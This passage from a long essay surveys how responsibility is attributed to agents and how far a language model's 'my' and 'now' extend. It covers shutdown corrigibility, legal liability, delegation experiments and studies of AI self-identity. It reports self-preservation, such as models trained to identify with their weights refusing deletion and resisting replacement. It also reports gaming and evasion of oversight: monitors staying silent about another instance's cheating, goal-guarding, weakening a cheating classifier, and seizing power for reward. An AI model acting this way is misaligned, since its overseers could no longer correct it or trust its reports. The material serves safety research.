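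The but-for rule closes this loophole, but it includes almost everything. The file would not have been deleted without the owner who wrote it, the teacher who taught the helper to type, or the director's grandmother. The rule also leaves out acts it should include. If the director and his deputy both ask for the deletion, and the helper would have obeyed either of them, the file would have been deleted without the director's request, so the deletion isn't on his list. By the same reasoning, it isn't on the deputy's. Two people could therefore keep a deletion off both their lists by both asking for it. The result also depends on what "without the agent" means. If the company would otherwise have hired a clumsier director who wiped the disk in January, the file would have been lost anyway, so the deletion that the actual director ordered is not on his list.

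The control rule handles these cases better. The director and his deputy both gave the order, and the grandmother could not have stopped it. But as in Armstrong's robot example, the rule rewards giving up control, so a director going on holiday has a reason to leave his phone at home. The rule also assigns more acts and outcomes to an agent as the agent becomes able to do more. If the director has a password for every computer in the building, he could stop nearly everything that happens on them, so nearly all of it counts as his, even if he knows nothing about it.

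One could fix the control rule by also counting control that the agent used to have. The director could have stopped the copy before he left, so leaving the phone behind would no longer keep the copy's acts from counting as his. But he could also have prevented everything the copy ever did by not making it, and a rule that goes back that far is close to the but-for rule. Counting only what he could foresee would shorten the list of acts and outcomes that are his, but it would also give him a reason not to find out what his copy was planning.

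### Clinginess

The impact penalty with the whole-episode baseline, described earlier, is a form of the but-for rule. It penalizes an agent for every difference between the actual world and the world in which the agent did nothing. Suppose the director is a program with such a penalty, and loses a point for every deleted file that would have survived if nobody had switched the program on. It announces that the disk is nearly full, and six members of staff then delete 40 files from their own folders. They chose which files to delete, but they would not have deleted any without the announcement, so the program loses 40 points. It could have avoided this by not making the announcement, or by locking the staff out of their folders first.

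Turner called this problem "clinginess". A clingy agent holds back from having certain effects itself, and also stops other people from having them.

The natural fix is to excuse the program for whatever other people decide to do. It is then not penalized for the announcement, but it is also not penalized for a bribe, or for threatening to dismiss anybody who hasn't deleted the file by Friday. This rule gives an agent a reason to get other people to make changes it would be penalized for making itself, whereas penalizing it for every change gives it a reason to take away their freedom.

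Turner looked for a comparison that would separate the two kinds of effect. In one attempt, the agent compares what happened with what would have happened if it had done nothing and the people around it had acted exactly as they did. This works as long as nobody's options depend on what the agent did earlier. But suppose a robot pushes a vase to the left and a person then decides to smash it. If the robot had done nothing, the same swing would have missed the vase, so the comparison counts the smashing as the robot's effect even though the person chose it.

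He eventually found a more careful comparison that counts only the robot's own effects against it, but it is safe only if nobody can corrupt the people around the robot. It treats a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint the same as one who breaks it for his own reasons. Turner doubted that anyone could tell these cases apart without a value judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable. He later stopped trying to sort effects by who caused them and measured the agent's power instead, which led to the problems with subagents.

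### What an agent makes

A narrower rule would leave other people out and make an agent answerable only for what it creates. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, propose such a requirement for AI systems with a shutdown button. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. Its goal should make it shut down when somebody presses the button, and give it no reason to prevent or cause a press. The system should have a reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise it should pursue its ordinary goal.

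Without the clause about subagents, a system could satisfy "I shut down when told to" by starting a second program that has no shutdown button and then stopping its own hardware on command. Soares and colleagues therefore make the shutdown score depend on what the system builds before the button is pressed as well as what it does afterward.

They then examine a design called utility indifference, a variation on an idea of Armstrong's. Let N be the score for the ordinary goal and S the score for a proper shutdown. The system takes an action a, and then somebody either presses the button or doesn't. The system gets N if nobody presses it and S + f(a) if somebody does, where

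f(a) = E[N | no press; a] − E[S | press; a]

E[N | no press; a] is the ordinary score the system expects after action a if nobody presses the button, and E[S | press; a] is the shutdown score it expects if somebody does. The correction f(a) makes the two cases worth the same on average, so the system won't give up any of its ordinary score just to make a press more or less likely. But S cancels out, so the value of an action is E[N | no press; a].

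In their example, the system writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose it takes a little extra work to write software that brings the machinery to a safe halt after a press. With made-up numbers:

| | Machinery that halts | Machinery that ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
| N if nobody presses the button | 99.9 | 100 |
| S if somebody does | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction f(a) | 99.9 | 1,100 |
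| Total if somebody presses the button | 99.9 | 100 |

The system chooses the machinery that ignores the button. It would do the same if the −1,000 were −1,000,000, because the correction offsets any loss under S. Soares and colleagues prove this for any saving, however small, and any loss at shutdown, however large. So drawing the boundary widely isn't enough, because even when S requires the machinery to stop, the system has no reason to make it stop.

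The same design also gives a system an incentive to have its own button pressed. Suppose N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the system only watches the coin, its expected N is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[N | no press; a] rises to 10. Under the last-act rule, the system never pressed its own button, because the arm did. Soares and colleagues still count this as a failure, since their requirement covers causing a press in any way.

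Soares and colleagues expect a clever system to look for loopholes in a penalty for building anything without a shutdown button. They think designers should avoid building a system that runs such a search, even if the search is likely to fail. They compare this kind of fix to putting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns the bread. Armstrong's grid supports them, at least in theory, because his robot gets around a penalty by exploiting how its designers defined power.

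According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's version of indifference avoids the failure with the machinery, but makes the system act as though it had false beliefs, so it takes bad gambles. A later variant, causal indifference, is meant to make a system prepare for the shutdown instruction without trying to influence it. Such a system would have a reason to build machinery that halts, provided its designers included the machinery in their definition of a proper shutdown.

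Soares and colleagues don't know how much effort a system should put into keeping its creations obedient. If there were no limit, it might waste valuable resources checking repeatedly that they would all stop. It is also unclear what stopping means for a system halfway through putting up a building. If the machinery stops at once, people nearby could be in danger, but taking the building down first would keep part of the system active for days.

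### What "created by me" means

A rule like this needs a definition of "created by me". A program that writes and starts another program has clearly created it. It is harder to say what a program has created if it changes one line of existing software, publishes a design that a stranger builds, picks the examples that somebody else uses to train a model, or persuades a company to start a project. These cases support Armstrong's doubts about a general definition of a subagent.

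Each of the three attribution rules can supply a definition of creating, but each definition has the same weakness as its rule. If an agent creates only what it builds directly, it can have a helper build the forbidden machine. If it creates whatever would not exist without it, a program that inspires a student to take up engineering is answerable for everything the student builds. If it creates only what it could have stopped during construction, it can start a process it cannot interrupt.

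Asking what an agent has created instead of what it has done may still make the problem smaller. Watching for a few kinds of event, such as starting a process or copying a file of weights, is much easier than tracing every effect of an agent's acts. An operator could also allow an agent to start new processes only through a channel that attaches a shutdown command to each one. This wouldn't stop the agent from persuading a person to build something, but it would cover most of what a program can make by itself.

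The definition also has to cover several generations of programs. Suppose the director's program builds a second program, which builds a third, and the third deletes the file. If the definition attributes to the first program only the acts of programs it built itself, the deletion doesn't count as its own. If the definition includes the acts of the whole chain, there is no obvious place to stop, and after ten generations the first program may have had very little to do with the deletion. Soares and colleagues' requirement avoids some of this difficulty, because each program can check whether the next one meets it. If obeying the button includes building only things that obey the button, the first program has to check only the second.

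Copies need a separate rule, because an agent may have no part in making them. Suppose an operator copied the director overnight without telling him. The copy would remember the promise, but the director didn't create the copy, so a rule about an agent's creations wouldn't connect him with the deletion. The file's owner needs a rule about which promises a copy inherits.

### How the law treats employers

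Courts have long dealt with people who act through others, and they don't rely on any one of the three rules. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites the main American legal rules. An employer is liable for wrongs that it authorised or later approved, and for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their jobs. It isn't vicariously liable when an employee acts independently and doesn't intend to serve the employer. For example, a California court held that a hospital was not vicariously liable for a sexual assault by one of its employees. But an employer that was careless in choosing or supervising its staff is liable for that carelessness, even if what they did was outside their jobs. In all these cases, employees remain liable for their own wrongs.

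Suppose the director is the helper's employer and deleting the file wrongs its owner. If the director asked for the deletion, both men are liable. If the helper deleted the file out of spite, to ruin the director's career, probably only the helper is liable. But if the director hired him knowing that he had wiped his last employer's disks, the director may also be liable, for choosing that helper.

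These rules close most of the loopholes. Delegating a task doesn't free the director of responsibility for it, and he may be at fault if he stops supervising so as not to be in control. The grandmother isn't held responsible. The same deletion can be on both the director's list and the helper's, so the director can't take it off his own list by adding it to the helper's. But somebody has to decide what counts as careless supervision or as part of the job. Turner hoped to avoid value judgements of this sort, and they would be hard to write into a penalty for a robot.

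A court ignores the director's idea of himself, as did the supervisor who read the log. So the director could gain only by changing the evidence, such as by destroying the email in which he made the request.

### Which AI did it?

This system works because people can usually find the employee. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household in 2030 that asks an AI model to speed up its internet connection. The model starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small, cheap models to look for nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. The small models no longer exist, and nobody admits to having run the one that approved the connection. It isn't clear how many AI agents were involved.

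Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which connects each AI's acts to a human being who can answer for them, from "thick" identification, which sorts the AIs themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches the unit that did the harm. They think we need both. If a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage and only Wal-Mart could be liable, the law would do little to deter the employee, who was the one person who knew about the plan and could easily have dropped it. They make the same argument about AIs, and say it requires only that AIs respond to incentives, not that they are conscious.

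Their example of thick identification is a pair of twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin does wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But suppose each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to everything Betty does, and give her own money to Betty before a court can take it. To deter this pair, the law has to punish both for what either does, as if they were one agent.

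On this approach, the boundary depends on how far the copies share goals. If the director's copy wants only its own bonus, fining the director won't change what the copy does. If each wants one of the two to get the bonus, no matter which, a fine has to hit both to deter them. But this gives copies that share a goal a reason to pretend to be rivals. Arbel and colleagues also admit that behaviour can be misleading, since two instances can act alike with different goals.

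Their remedy is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AIs would run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An act would legally count as the A-corp's only if it carried a digital certificate. The human owners, whose names would be on record, would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could then pass limited permissions to other AIs.

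The certificate connects each act to a human owner, which solves thin identification. For thick identification, Arbel and colleagues rely on self-interest. An AI needs money and computing power for almost any goal, and the A-corp would own both. A manager that gave wide powers to an AI with different goals could lose everything, so it would choose carefully. A-corps that chose badly would run out of resources and disappear. In the long run, the survivors should each behave like a single agent with coherent goals, and a fine for the A-corp would matter to the AIs that run it. This would hold whether or not those AIs regarded their copies as themselves, as long as the copies belonged to the same A-corp.

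This is a forecast about the outcome of competition, and careless A-corps could do a lot of harm before they fail. The certificate could also bring back the last-act loophole. A manager that wanted something illegal done could get an AI outside the A-corp to do it without a certificate. A court could treat the A-corp like an employer who ordered the act, but it would need evidence of the order. Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough, and suggest requiring A-corps at chokepoints such as access to computing power and American markets. If AIs could get computing power only through an A-corp, the manager would have fewer outside AIs to use.

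### Three ways to treat a copy

An A-corp is a fixed container for whatever copies are inside it. In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney and Morstatter (2026) consider rules that apply to each copy, and show that the same act of copying can have at least three economic meanings. The copy can be a new supplier that owns its skills, takes on tasks and keeps its pay. It can be extra capacity that the original owner licenses out, which adds no new participant. Or it can be a successor that inherits the original's standing commitments but not its money or its later history.

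Gurney and Morstatter simulated a market to check that all three can work. The market had 16 providers, an exact copy of each provider's planning skill, and 8 customers. The customers posted 64 route-planning tasks, which had to share four computing slots.

| The copy is | Participants at the end | Who owns the copied skill | Who owes the work | Who gets the pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new supplier | 40 | The copy | The copy | The copy |
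| Licensed capacity | 24, plus 64 temporary workers without accounts | The original owner | The temporary worker | The original owner |
| A successor | 40 | The copy | The original and its successors jointly | Whichever of them does the work |

The routes, results and completion times were the same in all three runs, so a complete record of what the programs computed would not show whether there were 24 participants or 40. This shows that the three treatments are coherent and that somebody has to choose between them. It isn't a discovery about real markets, because Gurney and Morstatter built the simulation to give the same output in each run.

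The choice matters to the owner of the deleted file. If the copy is a new participant, Monday's promise binds only the director, who has failed to keep it. If the copy is a successor, the promise binds both, and the copy can't say that somebody else made it. Treating the copy as licensed capacity is riskier for her. In Gurney and Morstatter's version, a temporary worker owes the work, has no account and disappears when the task ends. If the work went wrong, she would have nobody to collect from unless the licence also made the original owner liable.

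The simulation doesn't test such cases, because every task succeeded. Gurney and Morstatter also point out that no joint duty failed, and that it made no difference whether successors inherited money, since the providers started with none. Inheritance would matter a great deal in a real market. A successor that inherits debts without the money to pay them is of little use to a creditor, and an agent could keep its money out of creditors' reach by having a copy of itself take on the risky work.

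### Experiments on delegating selfish choices

Courts and designers can set a boundary in writing, but people also have their own habits for deciding who did what. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three laboratory experiments in which one person repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, report the explanation that the person who hires feels less responsible, while the agent feels that he is only carrying out orders. If so, the two use different rules, and neither treats the result as their own, because the hirer attributes it to whoever acted last and the agent attributes it to whoever gave the orders.

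Bartling and Fischbacher measured how other people assign the blame. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, each with a "dictator", a possible delegate and two receivers. The dictator could either choose between a fair split of 20 points (5 for each player) and an unfair one (9 each for the dictator and the delegate, 1 for each receiver), or have the delegate choose instead. In some versions, one receiver, picked at random, could pay a point to take up to seven points from the other players. A point was worth three Swiss francs, or about $2.40.

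When the dictator delegated the choice and the delegate chose the unfair split, the receivers punished mainly the delegate and almost spared the dictator. They knew that the dictator had handed over the choice and that he gained as much from the unfair split as the delegate did. The but-for rule would attribute the result to both men, but the receivers' punishments were much closer to the last-act rule.

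About 40% of delegates chose the unfair split, so before punishment a dictator who delegated earned about 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.6 points on average, compared with 9 for choosing the unfair split himself. Bartling and Fischbacher found that delegating still earned dictators the most after punishment, so punishment must have taken more than 2.4 points on average from those who chose the unfair split themselves. Dictators seem to have understood this, since they delegated three times as often when receivers could punish as when they couldn't. In a ten-round version, dictators delegated more as the rounds went on, but receivers did not learn to blame them more.

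In another version, the dictator could let a die decide, with a 40% chance of the unfair split. This shifted some of the blame away from him, but less than delegating to a person did. When he could only choose the fair split or delegate, which made delegating the less kind option, the receivers blamed him slightly more than in the main version.

Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern with a measure of responsibility based on how much each player's act changed the chance of the unfair split. The measure resembles the but-for rule but allows degrees of responsibility. A dictator who delegates creates a 40% chance of the unfair split, and a delegate who chooses it raises that chance to 100%. The measure predicted punishments better than theories that say people punish unequal results or unkind intentions.

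All of the players were people, so the experiments are not evidence that an AI would redraw its own boundary. The dictators may not have redrawn theirs either. Someone who delegates to avoid punishment only has to predict whom the receivers will blame, and he can do that while privately regarding the result as his own doing. The reduced responsibility that people felt in Hamman and colleagues' experiments is closer to narrowing the self, because it is about what they think they have done.

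A dictator can also exploit the receivers' habit without giving the delegate a real choice. Oexl and Grossman (2013), in *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary*, let the delegate choose only between two unfair splits. Dictators who used such a delegate still received less punishment, and earned more, than those who made the selfish choice directly. The delegate received more punishment than when the dictator chose, although he could not make the outcome fair and so would not be blamed under the control rule. An agent scored by judges like these could improve its score by delegating the harmful choice to a powerless helper.

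## How far "my" and "now" reach in trained language models

A person grows up with one body, so who "I" refers to is seldom in doubt. A language model learns its idea of "I" from text and training, and the companies that build these models have left much of that idea undefined. Hao and Ho (2026) point out in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* that OpenAI's published rules for its models define the "assistant" only as the participant the user interacts with. Anthropic's rules describe its model Claude as a character that controls a network's output, but don't specify how the character and the network are related.

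This gap matters for a goal such as "my reward is high". Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A model trained this way might become a reward-seeker, meaning that it pursues the score itself. Its behaviour would then depend on which rewards it counts as "my reward".

### Reward for this episode or for every instance

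An on-episode reward-seeker wants only a high score for the current episode, the period over which training scores it. A beyond-episode reward-seeker wants high scores for a larger self, such as every instance running on the same weights.

Suppose one instance of a model writes a program and passes the tests by exploiting a fault in them. Another instance, which is rewarded separately, has to report any cheating. It gets 1 point for an honest report and nothing for staying silent. If it reports the cheating, the developers will repair the tests, and twenty later instances that would each have got 1 point by exploiting the same fault will get nothing.

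| Whose reward counts from now on | Report | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| This episode's only | 1 | 0 |
| Every instance's with these weights, added up | 1 | 20 |

Both kinds of reward-seeker predict the same events and want "my reward" to be high. They differ only in the boundary rule B, so a model could move from one row to the other without learning a new fact or skill. A model that wanted to follow instructions would have to acquire a quite different goal before it had a reason to stay silent.

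Which row describes a model matters to its developers because they may use one instance to monitor another. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that an on-episode reward-seeker would probably make an honest monitor, because it gains nothing from the other instance's success and might lower its own score by staying silent. That incentive disappears once attacks become so subtle that the developers couldn't recognise them, because the monitor then has no reason to expect a reward for reporting them. The monitored instance might also persuade the monitor that, after taking over, it will reward the monitor for staying silent.

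Redwood Research also describes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own weights and training inside an isolated container. An on-episode reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows that the developers will then not release it. A model that cares about the rewards of future instances has a reason to behave well until the test is over, because misbehaving could prevent its release. The test could help to tell the two apart, but only if the model trusts the offer. A model that suspects the developers plan to interrupt and retrain it may behave well whatever its goals are.

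### What counts as "now"

The reporting instance in the example could be the same model in the same conversation, a minute after it cheated. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current action, so an episode doesn't have to match a conversation. If developers reward a model separately for confessing to its mistakes, the confession is its own episode, even though the model can still read everything it did before. If training gives one joint reward to several conversations that contribute to the same project, they all belong to one episode.

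Training can also encourage goals that extend past the episode. *Two concepts of an episode*, a part of Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on AI systems that scheme against their developers, gives the example of a company that wants a model to maximise its long-term profit. The company can't wait ten years to score each action, so it rewards actions that look likely to pay off. The model may learn to seek those rewards, but if the company judges actions well enough, the model may score highest by actually pursuing long-term profit. Carlsmith still calls long-term profit a beyond-episode goal, because the profit arrives after everything that directly affects how training adjusts the weights.

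An on-episode goal can still be ambitious if the episode is long. A model that gets its reward after an hour of programming has little time to do anything drastic to raise it, but a model that treats its whole deployment as a single episode has months. Redwood Research thinks seizing power could then be a workable way to get a high score "now".

"Now" can also be shorter than an episode. Many training methods adjust each action according to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that come after it:

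Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. A "return-on-the-action seeker" chooses each action to make its return, Gₜ, high. With one reward at the end of the episode and no discounting, every action has the same return, so this model behaves the same as one that aims for reward over the whole episode. This kind of training therefore gives no reason to expect one model rather than the other.

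The best plan for the current action can differ from the best plan for later ones if some of the reward counts only towards a single action. Suppose an overseer can give a model's opening step up to 3 points that count only towards that step. Plan A earns none of these points and ends with a shared reward of 6. Plan B earns all 3 but ends with a shared reward of 4. The opening step has a return of 6 under plan A and 7 under plan B, so a model that maximizes only the current action's return chooses B, although every later step would have a higher return under A.

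Redwood Research suggests that developers might deliberately train this selfishness. They could then remove the separate points for real work, so that the steps would cooperate as usual. Each step would still care only about itself, and it is very hard to take over anything in one step. The essay doesn't rely much on this, because steps that gained control of the reward system could reward all the others while giving up almost nothing, so even slight goodwill between them might be enough to make them collude.

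How far "now" reaches doesn't depend on how far "my" reaches. A model's goal could be high reward for every instance with its weights, but only during the next hour, which combines a wide "my" with a short "now". Such a model might help another instance cheat within that hour, but it would have no reason to stop developers from changing its motives tomorrow.

### Being selected instead of being rewarded

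Reward-seekers belong to a larger family that Redwood Research calls "fitness-seekers". A pattern of behaviour is fit, in this sense, if training and the developers' later choices preserve it. A fitness-seeker pursues that preservation or something that leads directly to it, such as reward or return. The family also includes "influence-seekers", which want to shape what the AI does and will give up reward to do so.

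The "I" of an influence-seeker is harder to identify than the "I" of an on-episode reward-seeker. It might be the pattern of motives that survives training, whichever instance carries it. An influence-seeker has a reason to turn down the reward in an honest test, because accepting it would get that pattern removed. Redwood Research worries that developers who notice a reward-seeker and train against what they noticed will end up with an influence-seeker, which is much harder to detect. Most influence-seekers would still care only about the period in which selection takes place, not about power decades from now.

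### Which self training might favour

Before any reinforcement learning, a model learns to predict text, and text that mentions an AI usually calls it by its model name, as though it were one individual. Some developers then train the model to have the same character in every conversation. If the model later starts to seek reward, its concept of itself may well refer to the character or the weights rather than the current run.

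Later training could narrow that self whenever episodes affect each other. The instance that stays silent to protect later instances loses the point it would have earned, so training makes its behaviour less likely. Instances that share a large programming project face a similar pressure if each is rewarded for its own part, because time spent helping another instance lowers the helper's score. If episodes never affect each other, both kinds of reward-seeker get the same scores, and training can't favour either.

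In a forum comment, Alex Meinke accepts that training several agents together could favour narrow goals, but he thinks training on long tasks has the opposite effect. A model often sends parts of a long task to subagents that are instances of itself. It also has to carry on after "compaction", which replaces older text with a summary when there is too much to keep in view. A model does better at such tasks if it treats the work of other instances, and of itself before the summary, as its own. Meinke expects that current training includes substantially more such tasks than contests between agents.

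His argument depends on how developers assign the reward. If the main model and its subagents share one score, their actions all belong to one episode by Redwood Research's definition, and an on-episode reward-seeker would already cooperate with the other instances. The training would encourage a wider self only if the habit of cooperating carried over to instances that don't share the score, which may well happen.

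Meinke also points to an experiment at Anthropic in 2025 with a model that had learned to cheat for reward. Researchers asked it to write instructions for a classifier, a program to detect such cheating, and it reasoned about how to weaken the classifier without being obvious. The classifier wouldn't be used on that episode, so an on-episode reward-seeker had nothing to gain from weakening it. Meinke considers this mild evidence that the model wanted future instances of itself to get reward easily.

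The evidence is mild partly because the researchers had set out to produce a cheating model. A model that had turned against safety research in general might also have weakened the classifier, even if it didn't care about anyone's reward. If the model did care about reward elsewhere, its goal might still not have been indexical, because "my reward is high", with a very wide "my", is hard to distinguish from "there is a lot of reward in the world". Researchers could try to distinguish these goals by asking the model to write a classifier for an unrelated company's AI, since of the two, only the goal without "my" would give it a reason to weaken that classifier.

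A beyond-episode reward-seeker might also survive training by goal-guarding, which means hiding a motive so that training doesn't remove it. In the example, it would report the cheating and accept the repaired tests so that it could still pursue reward for every instance later. It would need to understand how training works and pass up frequent chances to help other instances. An AI that secretly wanted paperclips would find this easier, because training would give it few chances to get them. But goal-guarding models are more likely to pass developers' checks, so developers who discard models that look bad may end up keeping the ones that hide their motives.

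A 2026 forum post that weighs these pressures estimates that, if a model is a reward-seeker, there is a 55% chance it is on-episode, a 25% chance it is beyond-episode and guards its goals, and a 20% chance it is beyond-episode and doesn't. These figures are judgements, not measurements, and they don't cover how likely a model is to be a reward-seeker. The post's case for on-episode reward-seekers rests partly on the prediction that a model's idea of itself will be easy to change, which researchers can test directly.

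### Descriptions, boundaries and redrawing

If an experiment showed that a model treats other instances as itself, there would be several possible explanations. The model may be following a description of itself in its prompt. It may have acquired a boundary in training that stays the same when the prompt changes. Or it may be redrawing its boundary because this helps it meet a goal. To detect redrawing, researchers would have to keep the model and the description the same and change only what the model stands to gain.

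### Which selves models prefer

*The Artificial Self* (2026) lists six things that a language model's "I" could refer to: the weights, a character, one conversation, the model together with its tools and memory, a succession of related models, or all the instances running at once. Replacing the weights would threaten a model whose "I" refers to its weights, but would be more like growing older for one whose "I" refers to the succession of models. The paper reports that telling an AI to adopt a different self from this list can change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal. This is evidence that models follow descriptions of themselves. It also makes it harder to interpret earlier experiments in which AIs became hostile on learning that a newer model would replace their weights, because the hostility may have depended on an unexamined assumption about what the AI was.

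A companion post, *Models differ in identity propensities*, describes experiments that tested which of these selves models prefer. Each model received one identity in its system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. It then read several alternatives under neutral labels, in random order, and rated how it would regard switching to each.

In one experiment, 15 models rated seven prompts from −2 to +2. A prompt that identified the model with its weights averaged +0.59, and one that identified it with its character averaged +0.58. A paraphrase of the weights prompt, with the paragraphs reordered, also averaged +0.58, so the models were apparently responding to the meaning rather than the style. Prompts that defined the model by its membership of a research collaboration or by a list of rules got negative ratings (−0.81 and −0.96). The lowest rating, −1.72, went to a version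 of the weights prompt with added contradictions, such as the claims that each instance is fully the model and that each is a completely separate entity.

A larger comparison gave 13 models all six selves, along with a minimal prompt that only named the model and called it an AI assistant. Ratings ran from 1 to 5:

| Prompt the model starts with | What it preferred |
|---|---|
| Any of the six selves | Its present self was the top choice in 75–96% of trials, with an average rating of 4.49–4.96 |
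| The minimal prompt | It preferred to switch in 84% of trials, and 11 of the 13 models rated the character highest, at 4.1 on average |

Models whose prompt identified them with the single conversation rated that identity 4.95, almost the same as the 4.96 that models gave the character when prompted to identify with it. With the minimal prompt, however, models found the character much more attractive than the conversation. Depending on the model, the identity being rated accounted for 22–55% of the variation in ratings, and the identity in the prompt accounted for 15–55%. xAI's Grok 4.1 defended its assigned identity more strongly than any other model did. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was more resistant, and never chose all its running instances as its favourite identity, even when its prompt gave it that one. The post suggests that OpenAI had trained its models to avoid personas that spread between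 conversations, and that this also made GPT-5.2 less likely to choose a collective self.

The results from the minimal prompt are some evidence that models have preferences of their own about how to describe themselves. But a model may prefer one description without the boundary it draws guiding the model's behaviour. The ratings come from a single question about a hypothetical switch, and companies train their models in how to talk about themselves. *Models differ in identity propensities* acknowledges that this training may have shaped the answers, particularly about how uncertain a model should be about its own nature.

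A later extension casts more doubt on what these preferences mean. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* added contradictions to the prompts for all the selves, and ran 4,200 trials on five models. The models rated every coherent identity above its contradictory version on average. But in 36 of 48 set-ups, a model whose own prompt was contradictory gave that identity the highest average rating, and in the other 12 it came second. (These are averages over the five models. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 put their own identity first every time, while the more capable models did so less often.)

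In one trial, Grok 4.3 complained of contradictions in two other identities but called its own consistent, though it was just as contradictory. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions in its own prompt but often accepted them, sometimes by calling them productive and sometimes by deciding that the experimenters had planted them and disregarding those sentences. It didn't make such excuses for contradictory identities that it was only being offered.

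So when a model keeps the self given in its prompt, this may only show that it accepts the prompt. The excuses look a little like redrawing, since the model interprets the same sentences more generously when they are about itself. But it gains only a more consistent answer, and it is defending a self that somebody else chose.

### Training a boundary into a model

Hao and Ho changed the models instead of their prompts. They trained separate versions of each of five openly available models to identify with one of five things: its weights, the running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short question-and-answer exchanges about what "I" refers to, when something counts as the same "I", and when it ends. Another AI model checked that the exchanges contained no wishes, intentions or value judgements.

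The researchers then proposed to end one thing permanently, for example by deleting every copy of the weights, while keeping everything else the same. In another scenario, each model had to rank what to carry over to a new deployment. They also told each model about a separate deployment with the same weights, context, goal and preferences, and asked whether that deployment was the same "I".

| What the model learned to call "I" | Rise in refusals to end it, in percentage points | Rise in ranking it first to keep | Says an identical deployment is itself |
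|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 45 | 74 | 70% |
| Running process | 52 | 45 | 0% |
| Model family | 27 | 55 | 39% |
| Goal | 8 | 46 | 80% |
| Preferences | 24 | 4 | 83% |

The rises are relative to the untrained models, which identified an identical deployment as themselves less than 1% of the time. A running process and a family can't be carried over, so the ranking used stored context and old versions of the model instead. The models didn't become more protective in general, as a version's refusals fell in 14 of 20 comparisons for things it had not learned to call "I". The 39% for the family probably understates kinship, because in many of the negative answers the model described both deployments as parts of one larger self.

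The versions that identified with their weights illustrate a stable boundary. They often refused to let a maintainer delete every copy of those weights. But if the maintainer proposed to shut them down and hand the work to an identical deployment, they approved 74% of the time, compared with 47% for the untrained models. If the replacement was an unrelated model, they approved only 18% of the time. Such a model applies the same boundary rule in both cases. It can approve a handover to a copy and still want to survive, because its weights still exist in the copy but not in an unrelated model.

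This is good evidence that training can give a model a boundary that affects its choices outside the training examples. But refusing the deletion follows easily from "I end when these weights are gone", since most human writing treats one's own end as something to avoid. The choices were also answers to written scenarios, in which no actual weights would be deleted.

Models trained to identify with their weights were more willing to copy themselves, but mostly because they were more willing to copy anything. They approved a pointless copy of their own deployment 53% of the time, compared with 15% for untrained models. They also approved 29% of pointless copies of an unrelated deployment, while the untrained models approved none. The preference for copying oneself therefore rose only from 15 to 24 percentage points. Hao and Ho also report that models with a self that can exist in several places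 tend, when given control over a successor, to build it as their own continuation.

Untrained models almost never recognised an identical deployment as themselves. This is puzzling because most models in the earlier comparison preferred to identify with their character, which an identical deployment shares. The two experiments used different models, but their questions also differed. A model can prefer a description of itself as a pattern without having inferred that the pattern might be running elsewhere. If so, its boundary rule may give no clear answer about copies until somebody asks, and 1,200 short exchanges are enough to supply one.

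That supports the idea that a small change could turn an on-episode reward-seeker into a beyond-episode one. It doesn't show that the change would happen during ordinary training, and none of Hao and Ho's models was built to seek reward.

### Playing against oneself

Games can also test how far a model's "my" extends, because the best move depends on whose points the model counts as its own. Long and Teplica (2025) used a 20-round public goods game in *The AI in the Mirror*. In each round, two players got 10 points each and decided how many to put into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. Each point contributed returned 0.8 to each player, so the contributor lost 0.2 and the other player gained 0.8. A selfish player should therefore contribute nothing, while a player that counted the other's points as its own should contribute everything, because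 the two together gained 0.6 for every point contributed.

Long and Teplica told each of four models that the other player was either "another AI agent" or the model with its own name. In their first study, the second statement was false, because GPT-4o was paired with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. They also told each model to prioritise collective welfare or its own payoff, or gave it only the rules.

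When both players had the selfish instruction, all four models contributed more if they were told they were playing themselves, by about 2 to 3.3 points per round on average. When both had the collective instruction, all four contributed less if told this, by about 0.4 to 2.8 points. A wider self that includes the other player would explain the increase but not the decrease. The models with the collective instruction may have expected a player with their own abilities to cheat them, and Long and Teplica suspect something similar, but the models seldom mentioned playing themselves when they gave their reasons.

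The effect also depended on the wording. Long and Teplica had repeated the rules and the opponent's name in every round, and Sonnet 4's output sometimes mentioned this, in one case referring to a seventh reminder. When they rephrased the instructions, dropped the reminders and stopped asking for reasons, the largest average difference fell from 4.2 points to 1.3. In games between two selfish players, the increase disappeared for Llama 4 and Qwen3 and shrank to about half a point or less for the others. They call the effect slightly less pronounced in this version, which seems to understate the change.

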